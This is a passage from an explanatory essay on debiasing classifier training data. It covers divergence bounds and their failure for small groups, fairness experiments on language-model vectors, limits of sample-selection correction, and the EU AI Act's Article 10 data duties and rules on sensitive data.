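The last two columns show how a model trained on the new data performs on people with the original features. None of the changes helps them. Raising one mean more than doubles the gap, because the model learns a cutoff of 1 for group 0, and half of that group's positive members score below it. The change with the smallest distance also makes group 1 look harder to predict than it is, raising its error on the new data from 16 to 23 percent. If group 0's standard deviations can change as well, the distance when only that group is changed falls to about 0.042 nats.

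Transforming new applicants' scores wouldn't solve this, because the changes in the table move positive and negative members differently, and nobody knows a new applicant's label. A transformation that uses only the score and the group can't lower group 0's error below 31 percent, since it adds no information about who is positive. Lower error on ideal data therefore suggests what better measurement might achieve, but editing the file can't produce that improvement.

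Sharma and colleagues also give limits for the original data. If the KL divergence is D, the model's error rates on the two distributions differ by at most √(2D), and the gap in true positive rates on the original is at most √(8D). For the change with a divergence of 0.0625 nats, these limits are 35 and 71 percentage points, while the actual figures are about 8 and 15.

The second limit fails for small groups. Suppose group 0 is one person in a thousand and its score is unrelated to the label, while group 1's means are 0 and 4. Moving each of group 0's means by 2, in opposite directions, produces a KL divergence of only 0.002 nats, which would limit the gap to 13 points. The actual gap is 48 points, because the resulting model approves half of group 0's positive members and 98 percent of group 1's. The proof wrongly assumes that a true positive rate covers the whole population, when it covers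 only one group's positive members. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee a small gap when one group makes up little of the data.

### Experiments with simulated data and language models

In simulations with normal distributions, Sharma and colleagues compared changing only the disadvantaged group, changing every group, and matching the groups' means. Changing every group usually kept the data closest to the original. In one case it brought both unfairness and error to almost zero, while the other two methods moved the data much further from the original. Matching means didn't remove the conflict between fairness and accuracy when false approvals and false refusals were weighted differently. The error rates are for the changed distributions, so they have the same limitation as the example above.

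Two further experiments apply the method to a language model's internal vectors. The first repeats the earlier task of predicting professions from biographies, using vectors from Llama-2 7B. The method reduced the gap between men's and women's true positive rates in every profession, often by as much as LEACE or a method that matches the groups' means and covariances, and sometimes by more. Accuracy was between 0.77 and 0.79 with every method. These results are better evidence than the simulations, but the paper's formulas give a separate transformation for each combination of profession and gender, so they can't be applied directly to a new biography whose profession is unknown.

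In the second experiment, the researchers asked Llama-3 8B for angry film reviews while adding a vector to its activations that pushed it towards joy. Another language model scored the results. The steering worked less well for horror films than for comedies. Moving the horror vector part of the way towards its ideal version made it more effective, but moving it too far distorted it. Film genres are a harmless stand-in for social groups, so the experiment mainly shows that the method can make steering work more evenly.

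Sharma and colleagues suggest measuring bias in data by its distance to the nearest ideal distribution. But an accurate record of an unequal world would also be far from that ideal distribution. The distance measures how much the distribution would have to change for the best classifier to be fair, whether or not the data are accurate. The researchers acknowledge that real data may not be normally distributed and that their method is "no silver bullet".

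### The truth is not in the file

The main objection to all of these methods is that biased data alone don't reveal the true distribution. Jiang and Nachum concede that true labels are hard to learn without further assumptions. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) gives the exact requirement for missing records. If v(z) is the probability that a record of type z enters the sample, and v is the overall probability, then

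$$P_{true}(z)=P_{sample}(z)\,\frac{v}{v(z)}$$

Anyone who knows v(z) can recover the truth exactly, provided that every type of person has some chance of being in the sample. But v(z) usually has to be estimated, and the file doesn't contain the people who were left out.

Even an agreed overall rate may not determine the right reference data. Suppose B has two equally common types of applicant, with recorded approval rates of 20 and 40 percent, and everyone agrees that 60 percent of B is qualified. If bias flipped half of the positive labels to negative, as in Blum and Stangl's model, the true rates are 40 and 80 percent. If it multiplied everyone's odds by a constant, as Jiang and Nachum assume, they are about 48 and 72 percent. The recorded data fit both models equally well.

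One reply is that a correction can work without fully reconstructing the unbiased data. In Blum and Stangl's model, enforcing equal opportunity recovers the best classifier without estimating the strength of the bias. This result still requires that the groups have the same true rate of positives and that the bias be unrelated to features among positive members of group B. Blum and Stangl accept that equal rates may be unrealistic in some settings, but point to evidence that, for certain crimes, groups with very different arrest rates offend at similar rates.

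Another reply is that keeping the original data also requires an assumption, that the bias is zero. This is a fair objection to treating the record as neutral, but it doesn't justify any particular correction. The best answer is to collect evidence from outside the file. The lender could approve a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and see who repays. If that is impossible, it could measure the changed data against several plausible versions of the truth, as in the table of three cases, and prefer an edit that does reasonably well on all of them.

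### What European law asks of a dataset

This question has practical consequences under the EU's AI Act. *Article 10* requires the data behind high-risk AI systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors", and to have statistical properties suited to the people on whom the system is meant to be used. *Article 10 data and data governance*, which reflects the July 2026 amendment to the Act, keeps the requirement for representative data.

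The same article requires providers to examine their datasets for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to "detect, prevent and mitigate" them (Springlex, *Article 10 Data and data governance*). Providers must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, describes the obligation to assess datasets and correct their biases as new.

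These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products.

Representativeness and bias correction conflict only if representativeness is measured against the historical data. Article 10 instead ties it to the system's intended purpose and the people it will affect. On that reading, adding missing members of a group makes a dataset more representative, even though it increases the distance from the original. The requirement to avoid errors is harder to apply, because it counts against both inventing approvals and keeping labels that misjudge people. The article sets no distance measure or threshold, so providers will have to justify their own choice of reference.

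The amendment also changed the rules on using sensitive data for this work. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) calls bias detection and correction "a substantial public interest" and extends the permission to process such data beyond providers of high-risk systems. Under *Article 4a*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, an organisation may use data on characteristics such as ethnicity or health only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, and it can't pass them to anyone else. A lender that relied on this permission to debias its file by ethnicity could therefore not include the ethnicity column when it shared the result, so the recipients could not check the correction themselves.
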